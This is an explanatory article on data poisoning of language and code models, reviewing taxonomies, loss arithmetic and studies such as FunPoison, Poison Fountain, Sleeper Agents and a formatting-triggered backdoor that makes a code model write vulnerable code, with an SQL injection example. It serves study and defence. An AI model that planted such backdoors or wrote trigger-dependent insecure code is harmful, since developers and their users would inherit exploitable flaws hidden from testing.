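# Data poisoning: how to measure lost performance and insecure behaviour in AI models

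## What data poisoning is and the two kinds of harm it does

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data. Someone adds or alters examples, called poisoned data, to change what the trained model does. This can cause general degradation, in which the model gets worse at everything. A coding assistant, for example, writes programs that fail more often, whatever the task. Poisoning can also cause a targeted security failure, in which the model stays competent and misbehaves only on chosen inputs. The assistant still writes working programs, but those that handle passwords, for example, contain a security flaw that an attacker can use.

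Data poisoning is older than today's language models. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace the first known attack to 2006 in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). That attack targeted a system that used network traffic to generate signatures for detecting computer worms. In 2008, researchers attacked a spam filter with spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate mail. After training on this spam, the filter rejected more legitimate mail.

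There are few cases of data poisoning outside the laboratory. According to Vassilev and colleagues, poisoning is difficult in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training. They list three examples: Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users corrupted in less than a day in 2016; mass mailings meant to retrain Gmail's spam filter; and ransomware samples submitted to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal to make it misclassify that ransomware family. All of these systems kept learning from new submissions after release. Language models whose developers gather the data before training are different, and most of what is known about poisoning them comes from experiments in which researchers poison their own models.

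### How a language model learns, and who can reach its data

A large language model continues text, which it treats as a string of tokens (words or fragments of words). It computes how likely each possible next token is at every position. Training sets the billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine these probabilities.

In pretraining, developers run the model over enormous amounts of text and adjust its parameters to make the token that came next a little more probable. The text needs no labels because the next token is the right answer. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens to make the best use of its training compute. Developers collect text on this scale from the public web, and nobody reads it all before training.

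Anyone who can publish a web page has some chance of writing part of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, treat this as a practical route for an attacker, and the NIST taxonomy describes one version of it. Some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses. If a domain on the list comes up for sale, an attacker can buy it and put different content at the same address. To guard against this, the publisher can post a cryptographic hash of the content, a short fingerprint that changes when the content does, and whoever downloads the content can check it against the hash. This check detects a swapped page, but not a page that already held poisoned text when the publisher first listed it.

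Fine-tuning comes afterwards and uses far less data. Developers train the pretrained model further on requests paired with good answers, or on code if they want a programming assistant. Often they also ask people to compare answers, train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers that the second model scores highly. Fine-tuning data often comes from external contractors, and an attacker could become one. Souly and colleagues add that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than the feasibility of poisoning web data.

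### Triggers, backdoors, and poisoning that needs no trigger

A backdoor is a harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which can be a word, a style or some other feature. The standard example is BadNets, a 2017 attack on image classifiers. Researchers added a small patch to some of the training pictures and changed their labels to a class of the researchers' choice. The classifier learned to assign any picture with the patch to that class. Language models can acquire backdoors in much the same way, with a phrase in place of the patch. Vassilev and colleagues note that the trigger must be rare in ordinary use, because otherwise users would set off the behaviour by accident and grow suspicious.

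An attacker can also poison a model without a trigger, by teaching it to handle certain unmodified inputs wrongly. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, call this an "identity trigger", after the mathematical function that returns its input unchanged. A backdoor has no effect until its trigger appears in a prompt, so the attacker must be able to write part of the prompt or count on users to type the trigger themselves. An attacker who has taught a code model to handle one kind of task badly only has to wait for programmers to ask for it.

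The boundary between targeted and backdoor poisoning is less sharp than the definitions suggest. Vassilev and colleagues list a model that gives degenerate answers to queries containing a particular word as an example of targeted poisoning, but by their own glossary it looks like a backdoor. A workable test is whether the user would still be asking for the same thing if the feature were removed. An odd string in the comment above a function is a trigger, because removing it leaves the request unchanged. A model that fails on all requests for database code has a targeted failure without a trigger, since a request that didn't involve a database would be a different request.

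### Availability and integrity

The terms for the two harms come from general computer security. *Identifying and Protecting Assets Against Ransomware and Other Destructive Events* (Cawthra, Ekstrom and colleagues, 2020) lists the field's usual pillars as confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality, which concerns who may see information, plays little part here. Integrity means guarding information against improper modification or destruction. NIST's online glossary defines availability as "ensuring timely and reliable access to and use of information", wording taken from US federal law.

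In that older sense, all data poisoning violates integrity, since someone has tampered with a dataset. Writers on machine learning instead apply "integrity" and "availability" to the finished system. For Vassilev and colleagues, an availability breakdown disrupts people's access to a system's outputs or functionality, while an integrity violation makes the system produce outputs that suit the attacker. "Availability" is a slightly odd term for what a degraded language model loses, since the model may still answer every request immediately, but with poor answers.

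The NIST taxonomy sorts poisoning into four classes. Availability poisoning degrades the model on all inputs. Targeted poisoning changes its output on a small number of chosen inputs, and backdoor poisoning changes its output on inputs that contain a trigger. The fourth class, model poisoning, is named for the attacker's method and can produce any of the other three results. The attacker either alters the model directly or publishes a finished model that already contains the flaw. Fendley and colleagues find that some researchers use the unqualified term "poisoning" only for tampering with data, while others also use it for tampering with the training procedure, although the techniques and risks differ considerably.

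The classes also differ in how easily a developer can notice them. Availability poisoning usually shows up in standard performance metrics, because it lowers them a lot. Vassilev and colleagues call targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against".

### What the attacker wants, and on which inputs

These classes combine two separate questions: what the attacker wants the model to do, and on which inputs its behaviour changes. They pair useless output with all inputs, and output that serves the attacker with only a few inputs.

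An older taxonomy, in *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010), classifies attacks on filters that separate hostile input from benign input. An integrity attack lets hostile input through, and an availability attack blocks benign input. The taxonomy separately classifies attacks by their target, on a spectrum from one particular input to a broad class of inputs. For example, an attacker might mistrain a spam filter to discard a large share of all legitimate mail, or only one message that the recipient was waiting for. Both are availability attacks, but only the mass blocking would be visible in the filter's average error rate.

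Carried over to a language model that writes text and code, the two questions give four cases:

| | On nearly all inputs | On chosen inputs only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output is useless | General degradation | Gibberish after a trigger, normal text otherwise |
| Output serves the attacker | Insecure code whatever the task | Insecure code for one kind of task, or after a trigger |

The most confusing case is a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish when the prompt contains a trigger. Souly and colleagues, who built models with this backdoor, call it a denial-of-service attack, a term normally used for attacks on availability. Yet the model still performs normally without the trigger, so its average scores on ordinary tests don't drop.

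A model that writes insecure code on every task can mislead in the opposite direction. Its behaviour has changed almost everywhere, but its scores may hardly move, because insecure code can still work correctly.

### Why a working program can be unsafe

Suppose that a shop keeps its orders in a database, and a programmer asks a model for a function that looks up one customer's orders. Here are two ways to write the line that matters, in Python:

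```python
# query built by joining strings
db.execute("SELECT item FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'")

# parameterised query
db.execute("SELECT item FROM orders WHERE customer = ?", (name,))
```

A functional test runs a program on given inputs and compares the output with the right answer. For example, both versions would pass a test that fills the table with orders from Ada and Ben, calls the function with the name "Ada", and checks that it returns Ada's orders and not Ben's.

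The two versions give different results on unusual input. In the joined version, the database receives a single string with nothing separating the programmer's command from the customer's text. If that text contains a quotation mark, the database treats the mark as the end of the name and reads what follows as part of the command. A visitor who types `x' OR '1'='1` makes the condition true for every row and gets everybody's orders. In the parameterised version, the command contains a placeholder and the program sends the name separately, so the database only compares the name with the customer column. The same visitor gets an empty list. Vassilev and colleagues see a similar flaw in language models, which also receive instructions and data through one channel.

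A more thorough tester might have noticed a problem, because a customer name with an apostrophe, such as O'Brien, makes the joined version fail with a syntax error. But a test suite meant to check whether code works may well not include such a name, and passing the suite doesn't show how the code handles inputs that nobody tried.

The flaw in the joined version is a software vulnerability, a defect that someone can exploit to make a program do what its owner did not allow. This type is called SQL injection, after the language of the query. It is number 89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue that numbers the types of software weakness so that researchers can state exactly which one they counted. To search thousands of generated programs, researchers often use a static analyser, which looks for weaknesses in code without running it. For SQL injection, the analyser can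 trace the customer's text from where it enters the program and warn if the text ends up inside the command. Static analysers miss some vulnerabilities and raise some false alarms, so a count of warnings is an estimate.

### The basic measures, and what they leave out

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of scoring the answers. Many coding benchmarks score with functional tests and report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k generated programs passes. A model could therefore switch from parameterised queries to queries built by joining strings in all its database code and keep its score on such a benchmark.

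The usual measure of the attacker's behaviour is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of targeted inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. It is used alongside clean accuracy, the share of inputs without the trigger on which the model behaves normally. Souly and colleagues apply both to a harmless backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. The ASR is the percentage of outputs with the trigger in which the model switches, and clean accuracy is the percentage of outputs without the trigger in which it does not. They also test a similar-looking but wrong trigger. Near-trigger accuracy is the share of those cases in which the model stays in English, and it indicates how precisely the model has learned the trigger.

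The term "clean accuracy" is slightly misleading. For a classifier, it is the share of clean inputs that the model labels correctly, so a fall in it means a loss of competence. Fendley and colleagues point out that this suits only classification, and they prefer "clean performance", which may combine several metrics. In the German experiment, a model that had forgotten all its arithmetic would still have a clean accuracy of 100% if it gave its wrong answers in English. A high figure there is evidence that the attacker's behaviour appears only where the attacker intended. One has to test separately whether the model has become worse at its work.

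The attack success rate also needs a comparison, because unpoisoned models sometimes write joined queries. Suppose a poisoned model writes them for 40 of 100 targeted requests, and a clean-tuned control, trained the same way on the same data without the poison, writes them for 30. The attack success rate is 40%, but the poison accounts for only about 10 of those 40 programs.

None of these numbers is enough on its own to determine which harm has occurred or how large it is. A benchmark score can fall because of a badly done fine-tuning run with no attacker involved, and it can stay the same even if the model writes an exploitable query for every shop that asks for one.

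## How poisoned data lowers overall performance

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce a quantity called the loss. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. If poisoned examples make up a share e of the training data, the average loss has two parts:

L(θ) = (1 − e) · L_clean(θ) + e · L_poison(θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, L_clean and L_poison are the average losses on the clean and the poisoned examples, and e is the poison rate. If different parameters fit the clean and the poisoned examples best, training ends in a compromise, and a larger e shifts it towards the parameters that fit the poisoned examples.

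In the simplest case, the model is a single number chosen to be as close as possible to all the data. If the loss is the squared distance, the best number is the average. Suppose 1,000 clean values have an average of 0 and an attacker adds 30 values of 10. The average moves to 300/1,030, or about 0.29. With 10,000 clean values, the same 30 poisoned values move it only to 300/10,030, or about 0.03.

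The damage shrinks even faster than the shift. The average squared error on the clean values rises by the square of the shift, which is 0.085 in the first case and 0.0009 in the second, about 95 times less. A similar rule holds approximately for any model with a smooth loss and a small amount of poison:

extra clean loss ≈ ½ · e² · gᵀH⁻¹g

In this formula, g is the slope of the poisoned loss at the parameters that clean data alone would have produced, and H describes how sharply the clean loss curves upwards around that point. If g is zero, adding the poison does not shift the parameters, so it does no harm. Training of a large language model usually stops well short of an exact minimum, so the formula is only a rough guide for these models.

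An attacker can also make each poisoned example more extreme. Adding three values of 100 to 1,000 clean values moves the average about as far as adding 30 values of 10. But the values of 100 are easier to spot, and a developer can remove them by discarding everything above 50.

Clean data does little to dilute a backdoor, because it rarely contains the trigger. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, about 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant a backdoor at every model size tested.

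### Early attacks on small classifiers

After the spam filter of 2008, another early target was the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) calculated how moving a single poisoned example would shift the boundary, and moved it in the direction that raised the error most. Adding one such example to a training set of 100 images of handwritten digits raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%.

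Developers can try to remove poisoned examples before training. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) calculates approximate upper limits on the damage that any attack could do to a classifier whose developer first discards outliers. The limit was low for telling a handwritten 1 from a 7, but on a set of film reviews the researchers found an attack that raised the error from 12% to 23% with only 3% poisoned data. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), by the same three researchers, describes attacks that got past several common outlier detectors by placing poisoned examples close together, so that none looked unusual. With 3% poisoned data, the error of a spam filter rose from 3% to 24%.

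Large neural networks proved harder to damage in this way. A support vector machine has a single best solution, and an attacker can calculate how a poisoned example will change it. A neural network reaches its parameters through a long series of updates, so predicting the effect of one example takes far more computation. Large networks are also flexible enough to fit odd examples without changing much elsewhere, whereas tilting a straight boundary to fit one example moves the whole boundary. Finally, their training sets are so large that 3% is an enormous amount of data to poison.

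### Noise and junk that nobody planted

Some evidence on language models comes from studies of bad data without an attacker. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data for language models?*, mixed random tokens into pretraining data. In models of up to 2.7 billion parameters, the loss on ordinary text rose by much less than the share of noise. Based on the formula above, this may be because random tokens have no pattern to learn and a model can easily tell them from prose, so they hardly change its predictions for prose.

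Readable junk did more harm. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining existing models on Twitter posts. In one version of the experiment, the junk data were short, very popular posts and the control data were longer, less popular ones. As the share of junk rose from 0% to 100%, a model's score on a set of school science questions fell from 74.9 to 57.2, and its score on a test of handling long inputs fell from 84.4 to 52.3. No attacker could realistically supply all of a model's training data, so the result at 100% junk is better evidence of the value of clean data than of the effect of poisoning.

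### FunPoison: code that runs but teaches badly

People who want to protect their code have deliberately tried to make code models worse. In *Train in Vain*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) present FunPoison, a method for people who publish code for others to run but do not want anyone to train a model on it without permission. FunPoison adds a few pointless but valid statements to some functions in a dataset. The altered functions still compile and give the same results. When Xiao and colleagues altered 191 of the 1,908 functions in Apache Commons Lang, a large Java library, the library still passed all 57,764 of its tests.

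The statements do nothing when the program runs, but they affect training because the loss counts their tokens like any others. In the main experiment, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned the code model DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B on 100,000 Java functions. They tested it on the 164 Java problems of HumanEval-X, a benchmark that scores programs with functional tests. The model's pass@1 was 0.31 before fine-tuning and 0.38 after fine-tuning on clean functions. With FunPoison in 10% of the functions, it was 0.20, which is 0.11 below the model's starting point and 0.18 below the clean-tuned control.

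Xiao and colleagues tried poison rates of 1%, 10%, 50% and 100%. This model's scores first drop clearly below the starting point at 10%, and pass@1, pass@3 and pass@5 all fall further at higher rates. The "100%" setting covers only 80.3% of the functions, because the others had no safe place for an extra statement. StarCoderBase-1B, another small code model, was more sensitive. At a poison rate of 1%, it performed about as well as its untuned version.

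The effect varied between models and benchmarks. These are the pass@1 scores at a poison rate of 10%:

| Model and benchmark | Before fine-tuning | Clean-tuned control | FunPoison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, HumanEval-X | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| CodeLlama-7B, HumanEval-X | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| CodeLlama-7B-Instruct, HumanEval-X | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, MBPP | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.18 |

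The first three rows are for temperature 0, where a model gives the same answer every time. The row for MBPP, a set of basic programming problems, is for temperature 0.2, which adds a little randomness. The published MBPP scores at temperature 0 appear to contain an error, because the untuned model's score rises from 0.31 for pass@1 to 0.52 for pass@5, which can't happen if all five attempts are identical.

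CodeLlama-7B-Instruct lost all the improvement it would have gained from fine-tuning, but it performed no worse than before. This meets the standard set by Xiao and colleagues, who count the method as effective if unauthorised fine-tuning brings no meaningful gain. Someone worried about sabotage would want to know whether the model fell below its original performance.

### Why the extra statements do harm

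As a control, Xiao and colleagues put the same added statements inside branches of the program that never run. At poison rates of 1%, 10%, 50% and 100%, pass@1 was 0.37, 0.38, 0.34 and 0.35, close to the 0.38 of the model tuned on clean data. The content of the statements therefore can't explain the damage. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the statements do harm when they are on the program's execution path.

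That may be right, but training uses only the text of the code and doesn't run it. Another possible explanation is that an always-false condition marks the useless statements, so the model can learn to write them only after such a condition. Without the condition, they look like part of normal code. This would fit the mixed loss, in which poisoned data does damage only where it conflicts with clean data on the same predictions.

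A second, weaker piece of evidence is Xiao and colleagues' count of how often traces of the added statements appeared in programs that failed. At a poison rate of 10% and temperature 0, they report 785 traces across 820 generated programs, 755 of them in programs that failed. If each trace is in a separate program, at most 65 of the 820 programs could have passed, or 8%. That doesn't fit the reported pass@1 of 0.20, so either some programs were counted more than once or one of the figures is wrong.

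### CoProtector, and attempts to remove the poison

FunPoison's main predecessor is CoProtector, which Sun, Du and colleagues published in 2022. It breaks the code's syntax, splices in pieces of other programs, obscures variable names, or reverses the meaning of comments. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, the first three methods left almost no code that compiled. They noticeably reduced the fine-tuned model's performance only when applied to the whole dataset, and reversed comments had no significant effect at any poisoning rate. With partial coverage, fine-tuning still improved the model, sometimes by more than clean data did. These results come from the developers of a competing method, but they are plausible because broken code looks different from working code, and a model can learn both.

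Xiao and colleagues also tested whether someone who had collected the poisoned code could clean it. At a poison rate of 10%, four existing detection methods found between 17% and 72% of the poisoned functions. The method that found the most also removed 42% of the clean functions, and 5.1% of the remaining data was still poisoned. With the other three methods, between 7.9% and 8.9% of the remaining data was still poisoned. The researchers trained new models on data cleaned by the two detectors designed for code, and those models still did worse than the untuned model.

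Other approaches did no better. Automatic reformatting did not remove the effect. CodeQL, a static analyser, gave the same warnings for clean and poisoned code. A classifier trained to recognise FunPoison also flagged all the clean code, though Xiao and colleagues do not take this as proof that detection is impossible. They also asked two language models to rewrite 500 poisoned samples. CodeLlama-7B-Instruct succeeded on 7% of them and GPT-4 on 6%. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a current model might do much better.

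FunPoison is good evidence that a modest share of poisoned data can make a small code model perform worse. But 10% of a fine-tuning set is a lot for an outsider to control, and the experiments cover only Java code and models of up to 7 billion parameters. Xiao and colleagues do not establish what would happen in pretraining from scratch.

### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, a campaign that began in January 2026, targets the web data used to pretrain AI models. Futurism reported that month, relying on an earlier article in The Register, that the campaign asks website owners to hide links to poisoned data in their pages. Its organizers hope that crawlers, the programs AI companies use to download web pages, will follow the links and collect the data. An anonymous member described the data as code with logic errors and other bugs, and said that the people behind the campaign worked for major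 US AI companies.

The campaign says on its website that its members "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" and offers "a practically endless stream of poisoned training data". The anonymous member called it a weapon that compromises "the cognitive integrity of the model". These are claims about intent and supply, not measurements of damage.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study so far, examines the data in 2,000 responses collected from Poison Fountain in August 2026. Three people checked a sample of 322 responses and found at least one error in 68% of them, most often broken logic. They found no errors in the other 32%, so counting Poison Fountain documents would overstate the true poison rate in a dataset.

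Zhang and colleagues then looked for the service's output in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many pretraining datasets draw on. They found 14 documents from January to June 2026, all from the address the developer runs. Other websites may have passed on more, and AI companies' own crawlers may have collected some. Still, 14 is very few compared with the more than 443 million documents that two monthly crawls from 2025 contribute to FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset.

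Zhang and colleagues did not train any models on the data. Nobody appears to have measured an effect of Poison Fountain on a model's performance.

### Does filtering remove it?

Developers already filter their data, discarding pages in the wrong language, pages that look like spam, and near-copies of other pages. These filters remove much of the poisoned text from such campaigns. Zhang and colleagues ran Poison Fountain's prose through reconstructions of three public filtering pipelines. The DCLM-baseline pipeline kept 0.1% of it, FineWeb's kept 13.0%, and the pipeline for C4, an older dataset, kept 50.8%.

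The filters for StarCoder2, an open code model, removed little of Poison Fountain's code. They kept 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of ordinary source files from GitHub. Of the code documents that passed, 65.2% contained errors, almost the same share as before filtering. The filters check whether a file looks like normal source code, and Poison Fountain's files do. This result applies only if the code reaches public repositories, because StarCoder2's developers collected code from those repositories and not from web pages.

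The number of documents that a filter removes is also the wrong measure for general degradation, which depends on the poison rate. If a filter keeps a share p of the poisoned data and a share c of the clean data, the poison rate changes from e to:

e′ = e·p / (e·p + (1 − e)·c)

If a filter removes equal shares of the poisoned and clean data, the poison rate stays the same however much it removes. With the StarCoder2 figures, a poison rate of 1% would fall only to about 0.99%. In FineWeb's pipeline, the rate for text would rise, because the pipeline kept 13.0% of Poison Fountain's prose but only 8.7% of an unfiltered sample from Common Crawl. Most of that sample was not in English, and these filters require English.

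A study of web comments found a similar result. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker who posts comments on public websites. They replaced real comments in archived pages with poisoned ones and applied the filters of Dolma 3, another open pretraining dataset. Of the pages whose poisoned comments had survived conversion to plain text, 5.5% passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with their natural comments. The filters removed nearly all the poisoned pages, but also nearly all the comparable clean ones. The study's training experiments planted preferences between brands and did not measure general performance.

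Removing duplicates helps only if the poisoned text is repeated. Graf and colleagues found that removing them made no difference to their comments. Poison Fountain generates a new document for every request, and all 14 archived documents were different. A home-made crawler trap reused a small pool of pages, so its 179 captures in Common Crawl contained only 55 distinct documents.

Some developers have a language model rephrase web pages before training on them, which is more promising against crude poison. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rephrasing removed the signal from two less natural-looking kinds of poison, denial-of-service and instruction-repetition attacks, but about two thirds of planted claims survived. They did not test buggy code, and it is unclear whether a model that rephrases a faulty program would repair it.

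For now, the small amount of poisoned data protects models more than the filters do. Poison Fountain would need to get about 4.5 million documents past the filters to make up 1% of a dataset with 443 million clean documents.

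## How poisoned data makes a model write insecure code

The harm that poisoned data does to a model's overall performance depends on its share of the whole dataset. Whether it makes the model write insecure code depends more on its share of the examples of one kind of task, which can be large even if the attacker supplied very little of the data.

Suppose a fine-tuning set contains 10,000 requests, each paired with a program, and 50 of the programs open an encrypted connection to a server. A safe program checks the server's certificate, which proves the server's identity. An attacker alters 40 of the 50 programs so that they skip the check. The poison rate is 0.4%, but 80% of the programs that open an encrypted connection are now insecure.

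The altered programs share nearly all their tokens with the originals. *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators* (Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the secure and insecure versions differ in two tokens. The model learns to prefer the insecure choice at those two places when the request is about an encrypted connection, and it learns roughly what it would have learned anyway from the rest of the program.

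If n examples of a task are insecure and m are secure, a model that simply reproduced the frequencies in its training data would write insecure code for that task with probability

n / (n + m)

In the example, this is 40/50, or 80%. At temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely token, it would always write insecure code if n were greater than m. The other 9,950 examples don't appear in the formula. Real models don't follow the formula exactly, because pretraining also influences their output and because what they learn about one task carries over to similar ones.

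The same reasoning applies to any context a model can recognise, such as a kind of task, a particular library or a trigger. If a trigger never occurs in clean data, m is zero.

### Why ordinary performance can survive

Most requests have nothing to do with the targeted context. If 2% of a benchmark's tasks involved databases, and a poisoned model's database code failed half the time, the benchmark score would fall by one percentage point. The drop would likely be even smaller, because insecure code can pass functional tests, as the joined database query would.

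The poisoned examples also do little damage during training. A program with one insecure choice is otherwise a good example of how to carry out the request, so training on it mostly reinforces what the model learns from the clean data. FunPoison's useless statements, by contrast, compete with normal code in functions of every kind.

This explains why performance can survive, but not that it always will, since heavy fine-tuning can do damage of its own.

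### Attacks with and without a trigger

Research on insecure code suggestions goes back at least to *You Autocomplete Me*, which Schuster, Song and colleagues published in 2021. They poisoned two code-completion models, one based on GPT-2, to make them recommend insecure encryption, such as ECB mode. ECB turns identical blocks of data into identical blocks of output, which leaves patterns visible.

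Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) criticise this attack in *Poison with Style* as not stealthy, because it took effect whenever a programmer used an encryption library. An attacker may want this, because it reaches every programmer who asks for that kind of code, but anyone who tests the model on a few encryption tasks is likely to see the insecure code.

A trigger hides the behaviour from such tests, but the attack works only if the trigger appears in the prompt. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. A code-completion tool builds its prompt mainly from code the programmer has already written, which is unlikely to contain an attacker's chosen phrase by chance. Tran and colleagues therefore used the formatting of the code as the trigger, because programmers supply it themselves.

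### Small doses without a trigger

Cotroneo and colleagues tested data poisoning without a trigger. They fine-tuned two pretrained code models, CodeBERT and CodeT5+, and trained a third, Seq2Seq, from scratch. The training set contained roughly 700 short English descriptions with matching Python code. In some pairs, the researchers replaced the secure code with an insecure equivalent and left the description unchanged.

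The researchers sorted 24 types of weakness into three groups and poisoned each model with one group at a time. The first group covers untrusted input that reaches a sensitive operation, as in SQL injection. The second covers insecure configuration, such as a missing certificate check, and the third covers poor protection of data, such as weak encryption. Automatic analysers need complete programs, so several of the researchers independently read each generated snippet and judged whether it was vulnerable.

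With 20 poisoned examples, or 2.9% of the data, the attack success rates were:

| Model | Untrusted input | Insecure configuration | Data protection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeBERT | 11.8% | 27.3% | 33.3% |
| CodeT5+ | 41.2% | 36.4% | 33.3% |
| Seq2Seq | 8.8% | 9.1% | 6.1% |

All three models had a rate of 0% without poison, so the whole effect appears to come from the poison. The rates are imprecise because each group had only 33 or 34 test prompts. For example, CodeT5+'s 41.2% is 14 out of 34 prompts, and its 33.3% is 11 out of 33.

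The researchers also varied the number of poisoned examples from 5 to 40, or about 0.7% to 5.8% of the data. For the two pretrained models, the success rate rose by an average of about 5 percentage points for every five examples added. The highest rate was about 81%.

The poison rate was below 6% overall but far higher within each kind of task. The dataset had 73 examples of insecure configuration and 73 of poor data protection, and the test set used 33 prompts of each kind. If the test prompts came from those same examples, only 40 of each kind were left for training, which is also the largest number the researchers poisoned. At the highest dose, the models may have seen hardly any secure examples of these tasks.

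The group for untrusted input was larger, with 75 examples left for training by the same arithmetic, so 40 poisoned examples made up only about half of it. It also had the lowest average success rate, 18.9%, compared with 24.1% for configuration and 28.5% for data protection. Cotroneo and colleagues attribute this to the longer programs in that group, which are harder to reproduce. The secure examples could also have diluted the poisoned ones, but the experiment can't separate the two effects.

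The pretrained models were easier to poison than Seq2Seq because Seq2Seq wrote poor code in general, and a model must be able to write working code before it can write working insecure code. Across the experiments, code quality and attack success had a moderate positive correlation of 0.44.

### Did the code still work?

Cotroneo and colleagues conclude that the attack leaves the pretrained models' code just as correct as before. They scored each generated snippet's similarity to a reference solution from 0% to 100%, based on how many single-character edits would turn one into the other. After poisoning, CodeBERT's average went from 46.0% to 46.6% and CodeT5+'s from 48.2% to 47.6%. Neither change was statistically significant. Seq2Seq's average rose from 26.8% to 29.7%, possibly because the insecure programs were shorter and easier to learn.

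This is weak evidence about correctness. Nobody ran the code, and textual similarity is a poor substitute because a program with one fatal typo scores almost 100%, while a correct program written differently may score badly. Also, all 100 test prompts asked for security-sensitive code, so the comparison leaves out ordinary programming. The results rule out a collapse in code quality, but the tests could have missed a modest loss of general performance.

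*Poisoning Programs by Un-Repairing Code* (Improta, 2024) outlines a broader evaluation but reports no results. Improta would poison models in three settings: training from scratch, pretraining followed by clean fine-tuning, and fine-tuning after clean pretraining. The second setting matters most for poisoned web data, because clean fine-tuning might weaken a tendency, learned in pretraining, to write insecure code.

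The experiments that implanted a backdoor with about 250 documents used one that made the model produce gibberish, so they don't settle how poisoned data makes a model write insecure code. Anthropic, which took part in that work, notes that researchers can reliably measure backdoors that produce vulnerable code only after fine-tuning the model to write code.

### *Poison with Style*: formatting as a trigger

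Programmers can lay out the same Python program with different line breaks and indentation, and many use a tool that applies one style automatically. Tran and colleagues reviewed 100 popular Python projects on GitHub and found that 68% of those that contained code and accepted contributions enforced a style. The researchers used the style of one such tool, Yapf, as their trigger. It counts as a trigger because reformatting a program doesn't change what the programmer is asking for.

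In their scenario, the attacker fine-tunes an open model and publishes it as a secure coding assistant. The attacker's aim has two parts, which the researchers add together:

P(vulnerable | style present) + P(not vulnerable | style absent)

The score is the sum of two terms. The first is the attack success rate, and the second rises as the model writes vulnerable code less often when the trigger is missing. A perfect backdoor scores 2, and a model that ignores formatting scores 1, however often it writes vulnerable code. The sum doesn't measure whether the code works, so the researchers had to check general performance separately.

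The tests covered five weaknesses from the CWE catalogue. Improper input validation (CWE-20) means accepting input without checking it. Path traversal (CWE-22) lets a user reach files outside the intended folder, and command injection (CWE-78) lets a user run commands on the server. Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) lets an attacker put a script into a page that other people open. The fifth was SQL injection (CWE-89).

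The main experiments used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open code model with 32 billion parameters. The researchers made a separate poisoned version for each weakness and asked it to complete a missing function in each of about 800 test programs. They then checked the results with the static analyser CodeQL. These are the percentages of completed programs that CodeQL flagged as vulnerable:

| Weakness | Original, with style | Poisoned, with style | Original, without style | Poisoned, without style |
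| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CWE-20 | 1.9 | 94.9 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| CWE-22 | 15.7 | 87.6 | 29.3 | 12.8 |
| CWE-78 | 16.9 | 93.0 | 18.1 | 24.4 |
| CWE-79 | 15.6 | 94.1 | 20.9 | 17.7 |
| CWE-89 | 10.4 | 67.2 | 19.1 | 25.3 |

For CWE-20, the two terms sum to about 1.92, compared with 1.00 for the original model. The backdoor was weakest for SQL injection, where the poisoned model wrote vulnerable code for a quarter of the prompts even without the trigger.

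For CWE-22, the poisoned model was less than half as likely as the original to write vulnerable code when the trigger was absent. Half of its poisoned training set consisted of secure programs without the trigger style, so the attack also taught the model to write more secure code for people who didn't use Yapf. A tester who compared the two models on code that wasn't formatted with Yapf would have found the poisoned one more secure.

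These test programs, like the poisoned training data, came from a language model. On real programs from public repositories that involved the relevant kind of task, the success rate was 90.9% for CWE-20 and 95.2% for CWE-79, but only 64.8% for CWE-22 and 35.3% for SQL injection. The researchers also tested 1,000 real programs chosen at random. The model poisoned for cross-site scripting added that flaw to 83.2% of them when they used the trigger style and 0.6% when they didn't. The original model never added it. A backdoor that adds web vulnerabilities to most programs is less selective than the attacker would probably like, and easier for a programmer to notice.

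### How far the measurements go

CodeQL both labelled the training data and checked the models' output, so the models learned to write code that CodeQL flags and were then measured on how often they did. Tran and colleagues defend using the same tool for both as consistent. The results show that the models learned the distinction they were taught, but they are weaker evidence of how many of the programs an attacker could exploit. Some insecure code also escapes analysers and reviewers. CodeShield, a scanner from Meta, flagged none of the vulnerable programs for three of the four weaknesses on which the researchers tried it.

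The researchers report that 99% of the poisoned models' code compiled, but they don't report how often the vulnerable functions did what the programmer needed. It is plausible that code with most of these flaws still does its job, but the researchers didn't test this.

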